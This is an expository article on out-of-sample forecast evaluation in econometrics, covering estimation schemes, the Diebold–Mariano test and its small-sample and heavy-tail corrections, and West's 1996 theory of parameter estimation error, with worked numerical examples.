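# Out-of-sample forecast evaluation: West's framework, parameter estimation error and the comparison of combined forecasts

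## Forecasts, losses and a sample cut in two

Out-of-sample forecast evaluation means judging a forecasting model by its errors on observations that came after the data used to estimate it. Economists and statisticians use it to compare models of inflation, output, exchange rates and asset returns. A researcher estimates two or more models on the first part of a historical series, forecasts the rest, and scores the forecasts against what happened. One model will nearly always score better. The statistical problem is to work out whether the gap reflects a real difference in accuracy or arose by chance in the period studied.

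In *Asymptotic Inference about Predictive Ability* (1996), the econometrician Kenneth West developed procedures for drawing conclusions from forecast scores when the forecasts come from estimated models. Errors in the estimates affect the forecasts and therefore their scores, so a researcher who treats the estimates as exact can misjudge how reliable the scores are. Later econometricians extended West's theory, found an important case where it fails, and disagreed about whether he had asked the right question.

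### Why fit overstates accuracy

A forecasting model is a formula with unknown numbers, called parameters. A very simple model of inflation might predict next quarter's rate as $a + b\,\times$ this quarter's unemployment rate. The researcher chooses $a$ and $b$ to fit past data, usually by least squares, which makes the sum of squared errors as small as possible. The size of that sum is not a reliable measure of how well the model will forecast, because least squares fits chance patterns in the sample along with any lasting ones, and each extra parameter leaves more room to fit chance patterns.

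Hansen (2010), in *A Winner's Curse for Econometric Models*, works through a simple case in which the sample average $\hat\theta$ estimates the unknown mean $\theta^*$ of $n$ independent observations with variance 1. The sample average minimizes the sum of squared deviations from these observations, so it fits them better than the true mean does. Its sum is smaller by $n(\hat\theta-\theta^*)^2$, which averages 1. On $n$ fresh observations from the same source, its expected sum, given the first sample, is larger than the true mean's by the same $n(\hat\theta-\theta^*)^2$, so the more closely the estimate overfits the first sample, the worse its later forecasts are expected to be.

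The effect grows with the number of parameters. Hansen and Timmermann (2015), in *Comment*, consider a regression with $k$ coefficients and error variance 1. They show that using estimated rather than true coefficients lowers the expected sum of squared errors by $k$ in the estimation sample and raises it by $k$ in an independent sample of the same size. With four coefficients and 50 observations in each sample, the expected sum is 50 for the true coefficients. For the estimated ones, it is 46 in the estimation sample and 54 in the independent sample.

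Searching over models makes this much worse. Hansen and Timmermann also simulated a researcher who tries every regression with a given number of predictors from a useless pool and reports the best one. They set the threshold so that a single regression would exceed it by luck 5% of the time. With a pool of 25 predictors, the best regression exceeded it in-sample more than 70% of the time. On fresh data, the rate rose back to 5% only when a researcher using four predictors at a time searched through 4,845 regressions.

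So researchers hold out some of the data for testing. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) describes the simplest version, a single split into training and test data, and a common variation, K-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into K portions and uses each in turn as the test set. The order of the data matters for time series, because a model tested on observations scattered through the series is filling gaps between known values, which can be much easier than predicting the future. In *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022) accept cross-validation for some stationary series (series whose statistical behaviour stays the same over time), but out-of-sample evaluation in the forecasting sense always takes its test data from the end of the series.

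### The cut and the three schemes

The first $R$ observations form the estimation sample, and the next $P$ form the evaluation sample. In the theory, both grow without bound, and $\pi$ denotes the limit of $P/R$. With real data, a researcher has only the ratio $P/R$. *Testing for Unconditional Predictive Ability* (Clark and McCracken, 2010) reports ratios from 0.05 to 10 in published work, with equal splits fairly common. For a series of 200 observations, that range means evaluating between about 10 and about 182 forecasts. When the total sample is fixed, increasing $P$ gives more evidence about accuracy but worsens the parameter estimates by reducing $R$. Clark and McCracken noted that, as of 2010, the literature offered little guidance on where best to split the sample.

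The researcher must also decide whether to update the parameters as the forecasts move through the evaluation sample. Econometricians distinguish three schemes. Under the fixed scheme, the researcher estimates the parameters once, on the first $R$ observations. Under the other two, the researcher re-estimates them before every forecast, using the latest $R$ observations in the rolling scheme and all observations so far in the recursive scheme.

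Take 200 observations, cut them at $R = 100$, and forecast one period ahead each time. Then $P = 100$ and $P/R = 1$, and the parameters behind each forecast come from these observations:

| Scheme | 1st forecast (of observation 101) | 2nd forecast (of observation 102) | 100th forecast (of observation 200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 1–100 | 1–100 | 1–100 |
| Rolling | 1–100 | 2–101 | 100–199 |
| Recursive | 1–100 | 1–101 | 1–199 |

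The table covers only the data used for estimation. West and McCracken (1995) point out in *Regression-Based Tests of Predictive Ability* that later data still enter the forecasts under the fixed scheme. If the model predicts each value as a coefficient times the previous value, the 100th forecast is the coefficient estimated from observations 1–100 times the value of observation 199.

All three schemes are in use. *Macroeconomic Forecasting and Machine Learning* (2025) uses the recursive scheme, which it calls an expanding training sample, and mentions a rolling window as the alternative. Rolling windows appeal to researchers who suspect that the economy changes and that old data are misleading. The paper also divides the held-out years in two. It uses the earlier part to choose the model's settings and only the later part to score the model, because data that helped to choose a model can't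 provide an independent test of it.

(A warning about vocabulary: machine-learning authors speak of "fixed origin" and "rolling origin" evaluation, where the origin is the last observation known when the forecast is made. With a fixed origin, all the forecasts start from the same date and reach further and further ahead. The econometricians' fixed scheme holds the parameters still while the origin moves.)

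### Losses and tests

A loss is the penalty for a forecast error. Squared error is the usual choice. If inflation comes out at 3% and forecast A was 2%, A's squared-error loss is 1. Absolute error is another choice, and some losses penalise errors in one direction more than in the other. The loss difference is one forecast's loss minus another's in the same period. If forecast B was 5%, its squared-error loss is 4, and the difference (A minus B) is −3. The mean squared error, or MSE, is the average squared error over the evaluation sample. Errors of 1, −2, 0 and 1 give an MSE of 1.5.

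To judge whether an average loss difference is far from zero, one needs to know how much such an average varies by chance. If the differences were unrelated from one period to the next, their ordinary variance would be enough. Often they are related, because a forecast that does badly in one quarter of a recession tends to do badly in the next. The long-run variance takes account of this by adding up the covariances at all distances in time:

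$$\sigma^2 = \sum_{j=-\infty}^{\infty} \gamma_j, \qquad \gamma_j = \text{the covariance between loss differences } j \text{ periods apart.}$$

Suppose the loss difference has variance 4, its values in neighbouring periods have covariance 1, and its values further apart are uncorrelated. The long-run variance is then $4 + 2 \times 1 = 6$, and the standard error of an average over 100 periods is $\sqrt{6/100} \approx 0.24$, compared with 0.20 using the ordinary variance.

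The null hypothesis is the claim that a test may reject, here usually that two forecasts have equal expected loss. In the inflation example, it would be that A's and B's squared errors are equal on average. The size of a test is how often it rejects a true null hypothesis. If a researcher aims for a size of 5% but the test rejects in 12 of every 100 simulated histories where the forecasts are equally good, its size is 12%. Power is how often the test rejects a false null hypothesis. If B is worse and the test rejects equality in 60 of 100 histories, its power is 60%.

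A test's result can depend on how it estimates the standard error and on the critical value it uses. Shin and Schor (2026), in *ForeComp*, compare forecasts of current-quarter US output growth from the Survey of Professional Forecasters with a forecast of no change. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia runs the survey, and the comparison covers the 40 quarters from 2007 to 2016. They divide the average loss difference by its estimated standard error. The ratio is 2.79 in favour of the survey if the estimate leaves out correlation between quarters, and between 1.83 and 2.26 for several estimates that allow for it. Three standard tests reject equal accuracy at the 5% level, and four tests built for better size in short samples do not. One of the standard tests rejects with a ratio of 2.24, while one of the other four fails to reject with 2.26 because its critical value is larger, to allow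 for error in the estimated variance. Shin and Schor prefer the result of the tests that do not reject, since in their simulations standard tests often reject true hypotheses too frequently when the evaluation sample is short. That seems right with 40 quarters, though it leaves open whether the survey was better.

Two models are nested when setting some of the larger model's parameters to zero gives the smaller one. For example, the model $a + b\,\times$ unemployment nests the model that always predicts $a$, because the two are the same when $b = 0$. Researchers often compare nested models to find out whether adding a predictor to a simple benchmark improves its forecasts.

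### Two sources of randomness

An average loss or average error varies by chance for two reasons. First, it depends on the evaluation period. A calm decade makes most forecasts look good, and this variation between periods would remain even if the researcher knew the ideal parameters. Second, it depends on parameter estimation error, the gap between the estimated parameters and their limiting values, which are the values they would approach with unlimited data. A different estimation sample would have given different parameters, and therefore different forecasts of the same evaluation period.

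A small example lets one see both at once. Let a series consist of a constant mean plus independent shocks with variance 1. Under the fixed scheme with $R = P = 100$, a forecaster estimates the mean from observations 1–100 and uses it to predict observations 101–200. The average forecast error is then

$$(\text{average shock in } 101\text{–}200) \;-\; (\text{average shock in } 1\text{–}100).$$

The average error has two terms, one from the evaluation period and one from estimation error. Each has variance 0.01, so the average error has variance 0.02. A forecaster who ignored estimation error would report a standard error of 0.10 instead of the correct 0.14, and would too often conclude that the forecasts were biased.

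The importance of estimation error relative to chance variation in the evaluation period depends on what the researcher measures. In the same set-up with normally distributed shocks, estimation error adds only about 0.01 to the MSE on average, while chance variation in the evaluation period gives the MSE a standard deviation of 0.14. West's 1996 result gives a general formula for when and how much estimation error matters.

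Under the rolling and recursive schemes the two sources are harder to separate. Observation 150 is the target of one forecast and then becomes estimation data for later ones, so a single shock affects the average loss both through that target and through later parameter estimates. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) adopts the fixed scheme for this reason.

### What a comparison may be about

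The question "Is A more accurate than B?" can mean three different things, and much of the disagreement in this literature arises because researchers mean different things by it.

A forecast comparison may concern only the recorded forecasts. Someone has two columns of predictions, perhaps from a survey and a central bank, and wants to know whether their expected losses differ. How the predictions were produced doesn't matter, and there may be no model to inspect. Model-based forecasts can also be compared this way, by taking the predictions as given.

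The question may instead be whether the two models would have equal expected loss at their limiting parameter values, that is, if the researcher had unlimited data to estimate them. This hypothesis is called population-level equal accuracy. Clark and McCracken (2011), in *Advances in Forecast Evaluation*, note that for nested models it means that the larger model's extra parameters are zero. A test can therefore reject in favour of the larger model even when the smaller one had the lower MSE in the data at hand.

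The third possible object is the method that produced the forecasts. Giacomini and White (2003), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, use "forecasting method" to mean the model, the estimation procedure and the choice of estimation data together. Imprecise estimates count against a method because its user has to forecast with them. The corresponding hypothesis is finite-sample equal accuracy, which means that the two forecasts have equal expected loss when their parameters are estimated from the data at hand.

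The answers can differ for the same pair of models. Suppose the earlier series, with a constant mean and shocks of variance 1, has a true mean of 0.05. Model A always predicts zero. Model B predicts a mean estimated once from 100 observations, so B nests A.

- At limiting parameter values B predicts 0.05 and has an expected squared error of 1. A's is 1.0025, so B is the better model.
- As a method, B has an expected squared error of 1.01, since estimating a mean from 100 observations adds 0.01. A has nothing to estimate and stays at 1.0025, so A is the better method.
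- Suppose that in one particular history the estimate came out at 0.02. B's recorded forecasts are then all 0.02, their expected squared error is 1.0009, and B's record beats A's.

The two hypotheses of equal accuracy also hold at different values of the true mean. The methods tie at 1.01 when the mean is 0.1, although B is the better model. When the mean is zero, the models tie, but B is the worse method because it adds noise to its forecasts by estimating a parameter whose true value is zero. *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models* (Clark and West, 2006) makes this point about the larger of two nested models in general.

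## Testing forecasts as given: 1980 to 1995

Economists used out-of-sample forecasts as evidence about economic theories well before they had a good general test for comparing forecasts. Two studies from the early 1980s illustrate both what this evidence could contribute and the need for such a test.

### Forecast contests as evidence

Advertising and consumer spending tend to rise and fall together, and earlier studies had reached opposite conclusions about which drives the other. Ashley, Granger and Schmalensee (1980), in *Advertising and Aggregate Consumption*, used Granger's definition of causality, under which one series causes another if its past values improve forecasts of the other. They argued that a test of causality should concern forecasting because the definition does. They also distrusted in-sample fit in their own work because they had tried many specifications on the same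 data before choosing their models.

They had 80 quarters of US data, from 1956 to 1975. They chose and estimated their models on the first 60 quarters and forecast each of the last 20 one quarter ahead, without re-estimating (the fixed scheme). Adding past consumption to a model of advertising cut the MSE from 722 to 533, or 26%. Adding past advertising to a model of consumption cut the MSE only from 234 to 222, or 5%. They concluded that consumption causes advertising, and found no significant evidence of the reverse. One of their preliminary models shows why they held out the last 20 quarters. Using past advertising to predict consumption reduced the error variance by 13% in the first 60 quarters, but raised the MSE by 11% in the last 20.

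Was the 26% improvement more than luck? Ashley and colleagues knew of no direct test. The two models' errors were likely to be correlated with each other and over time, and to have non-zero averages. They worked around this with some algebra. If $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the two models' errors in the same quarter, then

$$e_1^2 - e_2^2 = (e_1 - e_2)(e_1 + e_2),$$

so the gap between the MSEs equals the covariance of the errors' difference with their sum, plus the product of the averages of the difference and the sum. They regressed the difference on the sum (measured from its average) and tested the slope and intercept together. For advertising, the significance level was at most 9.2%, meaning that two equally accurate models would produce a result this strong no more than 9.2% of the time. Ashley and colleagues called this "hardly overwhelming evidence", and said that they would probably divide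 the data more evenly if they did the study again.

The other study was about exchange rates. Major currencies had floated since March 1973, and several economic models seemed to explain their movements reasonably well in-sample. *Empirical Exchange Rate Models of the Seventies* (Meese and Rogoff, 1983) compared three of these models with a random walk, which predicts that the exchange rate will stay where it is. The models used money supplies, incomes, interest rates and expected inflation, and one of them added trade balances. Meese and Rogoff forecast the dollar's value against the mark, the yen, the pound and a trade-weighted group of currencies, at horizons of one, three, six and twelve months. Forecasting began in November 1976 and the data ended in June 1981. They re-estimated the models every month. They called this "rolling regressions", but they describe adding each new month to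 the sample, which sounds more like the recursive scheme. They also gave the economic models a large advantage by supplying the actual future values of the explanatory variables.

In the main comparison, none of the three models beat the random walk at any horizon. The figures below come from a variant in which Meese and Rogoff replaced money supplies with price levels, because the usual money demand equations had broken down. The figures are root mean squared errors (square roots of the MSE), approximately in per cent.

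| Dollar against | Months ahead | Random walk | Flexible-price model | Sticky-price model | Sticky-price model with trade balances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark | 1 | 3.17 | 3.31 | 3.78 | 3.68 |
| Mark | 12 | 12.98 | 15.25 | 16.89 | 17.52 |
| Yen | 1 | 3.70 | 3.70 | 4.42 | 4.18 |
| Yen | 12 | 18.31 | 21.80 | 20.55 | 20.65 |
| Pound | 1 | 2.56 | 2.57 | 2.78 | 2.94 |
| Pound | 12 | 9.96 | 12.51 | 12.28 | 14.77 |
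| Trade-weighted group | 1 | 1.99 | 2.18 | 2.29 | 2.48 |
| Trade-weighted group | 12 | 8.65 | 10.48 | 9.52 | 9.45 |

The random walk did not forecast well either, with a typical error of 18% for the yen a year ahead. A few other variants beat it, mostly by small margins and never consistently across currencies.

The random walk has no parameters to estimate, so parameter estimation error could explain part of its advantage. Meese and Rogoff raised this possibility but doubted it was the main explanation. In a companion study, they had taken the models' coefficients from theory and earlier research instead of estimating them, and the models still failed to beat the random walk at horizons under a year.

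Meese and Rogoff did not test whether the differences in accuracy were significant. The available test, from Granger and Newbold, required independent, normally distributed errors with zero mean and constant variance. When twelve-month forecasts are made every month, they overlap, so their errors are not independent. Dropping the overlapping forecasts would have left four per currency. They argued that they could still rule out the claim that the models were significantly better, since the models had almost never been better. That seems right, but it doesn't establish that the models were worse. Rogoff (2008) made the same distinction in *Comment on "Exchange Rate Models Are Not As Bad As You Think"* and reported that the finding had held up for major currencies some 25 years later.

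Clark and McCracken list Meese and Rogoff's work among the studies that made forecast accuracy an important measure of a model's quality. Researchers who wanted to compare models this way still needed a method for telling a real difference in accuracy from chance when forecast errors were correlated and far from normally distributed.

### The Diebold–Mariano test

Diebold and Mariano (1991), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy I*, proposed a test of whether two forecasts are equally accurate. It works with almost any loss function, and it allows forecast errors that are biased, non-normal, and correlated over time and with each other. *Econometrica* rejected the paper, but another journal published it in 1995, and by 2012 it had more than 3,000 citations. Diebold (2012), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, recalls a quarter-page report from a referee who was bewildered that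 anyone would care about the subject.

The test reduces the two sets of errors to one series, the loss difference, and checks whether its mean is zero. Diebold gives the example of two forecasts of US inflation, one from a survey, with an MSE of 1.80, and one from the prices of inflation-indexed bonds, with an MSE of 1.92. The survey did better in this sample, but it may have been "merely lucky". To carry out the test, suppose there are $P = 100$ quarterly forecasts, each made $h = 2$ quarters ahead.

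1. Compute the loss difference in each quarter, $d_t = L(e_{1t}) - L(e_{2t})$. Here it is the survey's squared error minus the bond market's.
2. Take the average, $\bar d = \frac{1}{P}\sum_t d_t$. This is $1.80 - 1.92 = -0.12$.
3. Estimate the long-run variance. Diebold and Mariano add twice the estimated covariances up to $h-1$ periods apart to the estimated variance: $\hat\sigma^2 = \hat\gamma_0 + 2\sum_{j=1}^{h-1}\hat\gamma_j$. If the variance is 0.36 and the covariance between neighbouring quarters is 0.09, then $\hat\sigma^2 = 0.36 + 2 \times 0.09 = 0.54$.
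4. Divide the average by its standard error:

$$DM = \frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{\hat\sigma^2/P}} = \frac{-0.12}{\sqrt{0.54/100}} \approx -1.63.$$

5. Compare the result with the standard normal distribution, which the statistic approaches as $P$ grows if the two expected losses are equal. A 5% test rejects equal accuracy when the statistic is above 1.96 or below −1.96, so here it does not reject.

Leaving out the covariance would have given a statistic of −2.0 and led to a rejection. If the averages and covariances had been the same over 150 quarters instead of 100, the correct statistic would also have been −2.0, and the evidence for the survey would have been strong enough to reject.

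The cut-off at $h-1$ comes from a property of optimal forecasts that Diebold and Lopez (1995) derive in *Forecast Evaluation and Combination*. The error of the best linear forecast made two quarters ahead consists only of shocks from the two quarters after the forecast. Errors for neighbouring quarters share one of these shocks, so they are correlated, but errors two or more quarters apart share none. Real forecasts are often not optimal, so the correlation can last longer and the formula in step 3 can miss some of it.

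The test assumes that the loss difference is covariance stationary. This means that its mean and variance are constant, the variance is finite, and the covariance between two periods depends only on how far apart they are. The losses of the individual forecasts need not be stationary, because if both rise by the same amount in turbulent times, the change cancels in the difference. Diebold points out that researchers can check the assumption, for instance by plotting the loss difference.

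The assumption of a constant mean can fail if one forecast is better in the early years and the other in the later years. Harvey, Leybourne and Zu show that the standard test rejects too rarely when the mean changes over time. The estimate of the long-run variance grows without limit because it includes the movement of the mean as if it were noise. In large samples the test then almost never rejects a true hypothesis of equal average accuracy, and it can also lose power against false ones.

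Because the assumption concerns only the loss difference, the test applies to any recorded forecasts, even those from a company's secret model. Diebold maintains that the test was always meant to compare forecasts rather than the models behind them.

### Short evaluation samples

The normal distribution in step 5 is an approximation for large $P$, and it can be poor when the evaluation sample is short and the horizon long. The estimate of the long-run variance then relies on many covariances, each computed from few observations. If the estimate is negative, the statistic can't be computed. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, simulated forecasts six periods ahead and found negative estimates about 20% of the time with 16 forecasts and more than 40% with 8. Diebold and Mariano had suggested treating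 a negative estimate as zero, which means automatically rejecting equal accuracy. Harvey and his co-authors cite four published studies that used the test with fewer than 25 forecasts at horizons of six periods or more, although Diebold and Mariano had expected negative estimates to be rare.

An early repair came from Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold (1997), in *Testing the equality of prediction mean squared errors*. They multiply the statistic by

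$$\sqrt{\frac{P + 1 - 2h + h(h-1)/P}{P}}$$

to correct for bias in the variance estimate, and replace the normal critical values with larger ones from Student's $t$ distribution with $P-1$ degrees of freedom. In the inflation example the factor is 0.985 and hardly matters. With 16 forecasts made six periods ahead it is 0.66, and the critical value is 2.13, so the original statistic has to exceed about 3.25 instead of 1.96 before the test rejects. The correction can't help when the variance estimate is negative.

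More recent repairs change both the variance estimate and the critical values. One common estimate weights covariances by distance, with the weights falling linearly to zero at a distance $M$, called the bandwidth. These weights guarantee that the estimate is never negative. A wide bandwidth captures more of the correlation but makes the estimate noisier. The usual theory lets $M/P$ shrink to zero as the sample grows, so the noise disappears in the limit. Fixed-smoothing theory holds $M/P$ constant, so the noise remains and the critical values account for it. For the 40 quarters of output forecasts described earlier, the default bandwidth in Shin and Schor's software is 9, and their formula gives a critical value of about 2.64 instead of 1.96.

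Shin and Schor also simulated the tests when the hypothesis was true. They compared a forecast of zero with a rolling average, and set the true mean so that the two had equal expected squared error. This design is a hard case for the original test because the loss difference stays correlated for much longer than $h-1$ periods. The table shows how often a test with an intended size of 5% rejected the hypothesis, averaged over four rolling-window lengths.

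| Version of the test | P = 75, h = 1 | P = 75, h = 12 | P = 1,000, h = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.7% | 16.0% | 4.0% |
| With the 1997 correction | 4.2% | 10.8% | 3.7% |
| Wide bandwidth, normal critical values | 9.9% | 11.8% | 5.0% |
| Wide bandwidth, fixed-smoothing critical values | 4.4% | 5.2% | 3.8% |

The last two rows use the same statistic, so the difference between them comes entirely from the critical values. Widening the bandwidth without changing the critical values made the results worse at the one-period horizon.

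Even with the correct size, the test has little power in a short sample. Shin and Schor also simulated cases in which one forecast was better, after adjusting every version of the test to a size of exactly 5%. With 75 forecasts, no version detected the difference more than 13% of the time. With 1,000 forecasts made one period ahead, the original test detected it 75% of the time and the fixed-smoothing version 81%. So a failure to reject with a few dozen forecasts is weak evidence that two forecasts are equally good.

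The test result can also depend on the bandwidth. With the same 40 quarters of output forecasts, the fixed-smoothing test rejects at bandwidths of 1, 2 and 3 but not at any of the wider ones. Shin and Schor's software plots the result for each bandwidth alongside the estimated errors in size and losses of power, so readers can see whether a conclusion depends on the bandwidth.

### Heavy-tailed losses

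A larger evaluation sample solves most of these problems, but it doesn't help if the loss difference has infinite variance, which can happen when extreme values are common enough. Statisticians describe such a series by its tail index $\kappa$, where the probability of a value larger than $x$ falls roughly like $x^{-\kappa}$. The variance is infinite when $\kappa$ is below 2. Squaring a series halves its index, so forecast errors with an index of 3 have finite variance, but their squares, with an index of 1.5, have infinite variance.

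Frederiksen, Matsui and Pedersen (2026), in *Heavy Tails and Predictive Ability Testing*, prove that the Diebold–Mariano statistic then approaches a distribution that is not normal and may be skewed. In their simulations, a test meant to reject a true hypothesis 5% of the time did so up to 70% of the time, however large the sample. They propose subsampling, which computes the statistic on many shorter stretches of the data and takes the critical values from the results. This method works whether or not the variance is finite and doesn't require knowing the tail index.

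Frederiksen and colleagues applied both the standard test and subsampling to forecasts of extreme losses on emerging-market currencies. The standard test favoured one model of changing volatility over each of nine competitors. With subsampling, they could not reject the hypothesis that simple forecasts from a rolling window of past data were as good as any of the more sophisticated ones. The result matters most for financial data, where tails this heavy are a realistic possibility. Meese and Rogoff had worried about heavy tails in 1983, so they also calculated mean absolute errors. They left these figures out of their paper because the rankings were virtually the same.

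### Forecasts from estimated models

Economists soon applied the Diebold–Mariano test to forecasts from models they had estimated themselves. The standard error in step 4 reflects how much the loss difference varies within the evaluation sample, so it may not include all the variation due to parameter estimation error.

In the earlier example of a constant mean, a forecaster who ignored estimation error reported too small a standard error for the average forecast error. The forecaster cannot detect the mistake from the evaluation sample, because under the fixed scheme an error in the estimated mean shifts every forecast by the same amount and leaves the spread of the forecast errors unchanged. For any $P$ and $R$, the true standard error is $\sqrt{1 + P/R}$ times the reported one. When $P = R$, a test for bias with an intended size of 5% rejects about 17% of the time. When $P$ is a tenth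 of $R$, it rejects about 6% of the time, so the mistake is small enough to ignore.

According to Clark and McCracken, Chong and Hendry (1986) were the first to observe that estimation error is irrelevant when $P$ is small relative to $R$. West's 1996 theorem made this precise. Keeping $P$ small is only a partial solution in practice. With 200 observations in total, making $P$ a tenth of $R$ leaves about 18 forecasts, too few for reliable variance estimates at long horizons or for the test to have much power.

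## West's 1996 result on estimation error

The simplest case of West's result is the earlier example of a forecaster who estimates a constant mean once, from $R$ observations, and uses it for $P$ forecasts. If the shocks have variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of the average forecast error is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{P} + \frac{\sigma^2}{R}.$$

The variance of the average forecast error goes to zero as the samples grow, so econometricians multiply it by $P$ to get a quantity with a nonzero limit. The result is $\sigma^2(1 + P/R)$, which tends to $\sigma^2(1+\pi)$ as $P/R$ tends to $\pi$. If the mean were known, it would be $\sigma^2$. More data doesn't remove the difference if the two samples grow in proportion, because estimation error and the chance variation in the evaluation sample then shrink at the same rate.

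Clark and McCracken derive the same factor, $1+\pi$, for any least-squares regression with an intercept, regardless of the number of predictors, provided that the shocks are uncorrelated over time and their variance does not depend on the predictors. West's theorem extends the calculation to other averages computed from forecasts, including average losses and loss differences, and to other standard estimation methods.

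### The expansion

Let $\beta$ stand for all the estimated parameters, from both models if there are two. Let $\hat\beta_t$ be the estimates used to forecast period $t+1$, and $\beta^*$ their limiting values. Let $f_{t+1}(\beta)$ be the quantity to average, such as the forecast error or the loss difference. The researcher computes it at $\hat\beta_t$ but wants to know its expected value at $\beta^*$.

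1. Approximate $f$ by a straight line around the limiting parameters:

$$f_{t+1}(\hat\beta_t) \approx f_{t+1}(\beta^*) + \frac{\partial f_{t+1}(\beta^*)}{\partial\beta}\,(\hat\beta_t - \beta^*).$$

2. Replace the derivative, which varies from period to period, with its expected value $F$. This is harmless in large samples, because the deviations from $F$ average out and multiply an estimation error that is itself shrinking. $F$ measures sensitivity: how much the expected value of $f$ changes when a parameter moves slightly away from its limiting value. In the constant-mean example, raising the estimated mean by 0.1 lowers every forecast error by 0.1, so $F = -1$.

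3. Write the estimation error as $\hat\beta_t - \beta^* \approx B\,H(t)$. Here $H(t)$ is the average, over the data used for estimation, of a quantity $h$ with expected value zero. For least squares, $h$ is the predictors times the regression error, and the matrix $B$ converts its average into the units of the parameters. In the constant-mean example, $h$ is the shock and $B = 1$, so the estimation error is just the average shock in the estimation data.

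Adding up over the evaluation sample and dividing by $\sqrt P$ gives

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt P}\sum_t f_{t+1}(\hat\beta_t) \;\approx\; \frac{1}{\sqrt P}\sum_t f_{t+1}(\beta^*) \;+\; F B\,\frac{1}{\sqrt P}\sum_t H(t).$$

The sum of $f_{t+1}(\beta^*)$ would vary by chance even if the researcher knew the limiting parameters. The sum of $H(t)$ reflects the error in estimating them. Both sums are approximately normal in large samples, so their total is too. The variance of the total is the sum of their variances plus twice their covariance.

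The straight-line approximation ignores curvature. Anatolyev (2007), in *Inference About Predictive Ability When There Are Many Predictors*, writes out the next term, which involves the square of the estimation error. That square is of order $1/R$, while chance variation in the average is of order $1/\sqrt P$, so the term becomes negligible relative to that variation when $P$ and $R$ grow in proportion. The small amount that estimation error added to the MSE in the constant-mean example was a term of this kind.

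### The variance formula

With $\bar f$ for the average of $f_{t+1}(\hat\beta_t)$ over the evaluation sample, the theorem is

$$\sqrt P\,\big(\bar f - E f_{t+1}(\beta^*)\big) \;\to\; N(0,\Omega),$$

$$\Omega = S_{ff} + \lambda_{fh}\,(F B S_{fh}' + S_{fh}B'F') + \lambda_{hh}\,F B S_{hh} B' F'.$$

The arrow means that the distribution on the left approaches a normal distribution with mean zero and variance $\Omega$. A prime turns a row into a column or the reverse. The formula has three parts:

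- $S_{ff}$ is the long-run variance of $f$ at the limiting parameters. The Diebold–Mariano test uses an estimate of this alone.
- $\lambda_{hh}\,FBS_{hh}B'F'$ is the variance that comes purely from estimating the parameters. $S_{hh}$ is the long-run variance of $h$, $B$ turns it into the variance of the estimates, and $F$ turns that into an effect on the average of $f$.
- $\lambda_{fh}\,(FBS_{fh}' + S_{fh}B'F')$ allows for covariance between the two sources of error. $S_{fh}$ is the long-run covariance of $f$ and $h$. When $f$ is a single number, the two products in the bracket are equal.

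The weights $\lambda_{fh}$ and $\lambda_{hh}$ depend only on the estimation scheme and on $\pi$. West derived them for the recursive scheme, and West and McCracken added the fixed and rolling schemes.

| Scheme | $\lambda_{fh}$ | $\lambda_{hh}$ | Values at $\pi = 0.25$ | Values at $\pi = 1$ | Values at $\pi = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive | $1-\frac{\ln(1+\pi)}{\pi}$ | $2\left[1-\frac{\ln(1+\pi)}{\pi}\right]$ | 0.107 and 0.215 | 0.307 and 0.614 | 0.598 and 1.195 |
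| Rolling, $\pi \le 1$ | $\frac{\pi}{2}$ | $\pi-\frac{\pi^2}{3}$ | 0.125 and 0.229 | 0.5 and 0.667 | – |
| Rolling, $\pi > 1$ | $1-\frac{1}{2\pi}$ | $1-\frac{1}{3\pi}$ | – | – | 0.875 and 0.917 |
| Fixed | 0 | $\pi$ | 0 and 0.25 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 4 |

The values of $\lambda_{fh}$ reflect how often a forecast target later becomes estimation data. This never happens under the fixed scheme, so $\lambda_{fh}$ is zero. Under the rolling scheme with $R = P = 100$, observation 101 is the target of one forecast and then enters the estimates behind 99 later ones, with a weight of 1/100 in each. Observation 200 enters none. The average total weight over the evaluation sample is 0.495, close to the limiting value of 0.5. The figure is lower under the recursive scheme because each estimate averages over more data, which gives each observation less weight.

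The table also shows why a large $\pi$ is most harmful under the fixed scheme, where all $P$ forecasts share the same estimation error and $\lambda_{hh}$ grows without limit as $\pi$ rises. It never exceeds 2 under the recursive scheme or 1 under the rolling scheme, because new data dilute or replace the errors in the early estimates.

To use the theorem, a researcher replaces each unknown with an estimate:

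1. Put the actual ratio $P/R$ in place of $\pi$ to get the two weights.
2. Average the derivative of $f$ over the evaluation sample to estimate $F$.
3. Estimate $B$ from the curvature of the function that the estimation procedure minimizes. For least squares, this comes from the average squares and cross-products of the predictors.
4. Estimate $S_{ff}$, $S_{fh}$ and $S_{hh}$ by adding up weighted covariances, as for any long-run variance.
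5. Subtract the hypothesized value from $\bar f$, divide by $\sqrt{\hat\Omega/P}$, and compare the result with the normal distribution.

### A hypothesis about limiting parameters

The theorem concerns the difference between $\bar f$ and $E f_{t+1}(\beta^*)$, the expected value at the limiting parameters. A test based on it therefore assesses population-level accuracy, even though every forecast in the data came from estimated parameters. *Evaluating financial tail risk forecasts* (2025) groups the Diebold–Mariano test with West's approach, but Diebold maintains that the test was always about forecasts.

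The distinction affects whether a rejection is an error. Suppose that in the constant-mean example the estimate happens to be 0.2 too high, and a test rejects the hypothesis of no bias. If the question is only whether these recorded forecasts are biased, the rejection is correct, because every forecast is 0.2 too high. West's hypothesis is that the model would have no bias at the limiting mean. That is true here, so rejecting his hypothesis is an error.

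### When estimation error drops out

In several situations $\Omega$ equals $S_{ff}$, so a researcher can test as if the parameters were known. West calls estimation error asymptotically irrelevant in these cases.

Estimation error is asymptotically irrelevant when $\pi = 0$, meaning that the evaluation sample becomes negligible relative to the estimation sample as both grow. Both weights are then zero. Chong and Hendry observed this in 1986, but with real data $P/R$ is never zero, and the theorem gives no threshold below which estimation error can be ignored. The size of the effect depends on the terms that the weights multiply as well as on the ratio. In the constant-mean example under the fixed scheme, a test for bias that ignores estimation error rejects about 8% of the time when $P/R$ is 0.25. The lowest ratio in West and McCracken's simulations was 0.25, and they found that even this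 was not always low enough to ignore estimation error.

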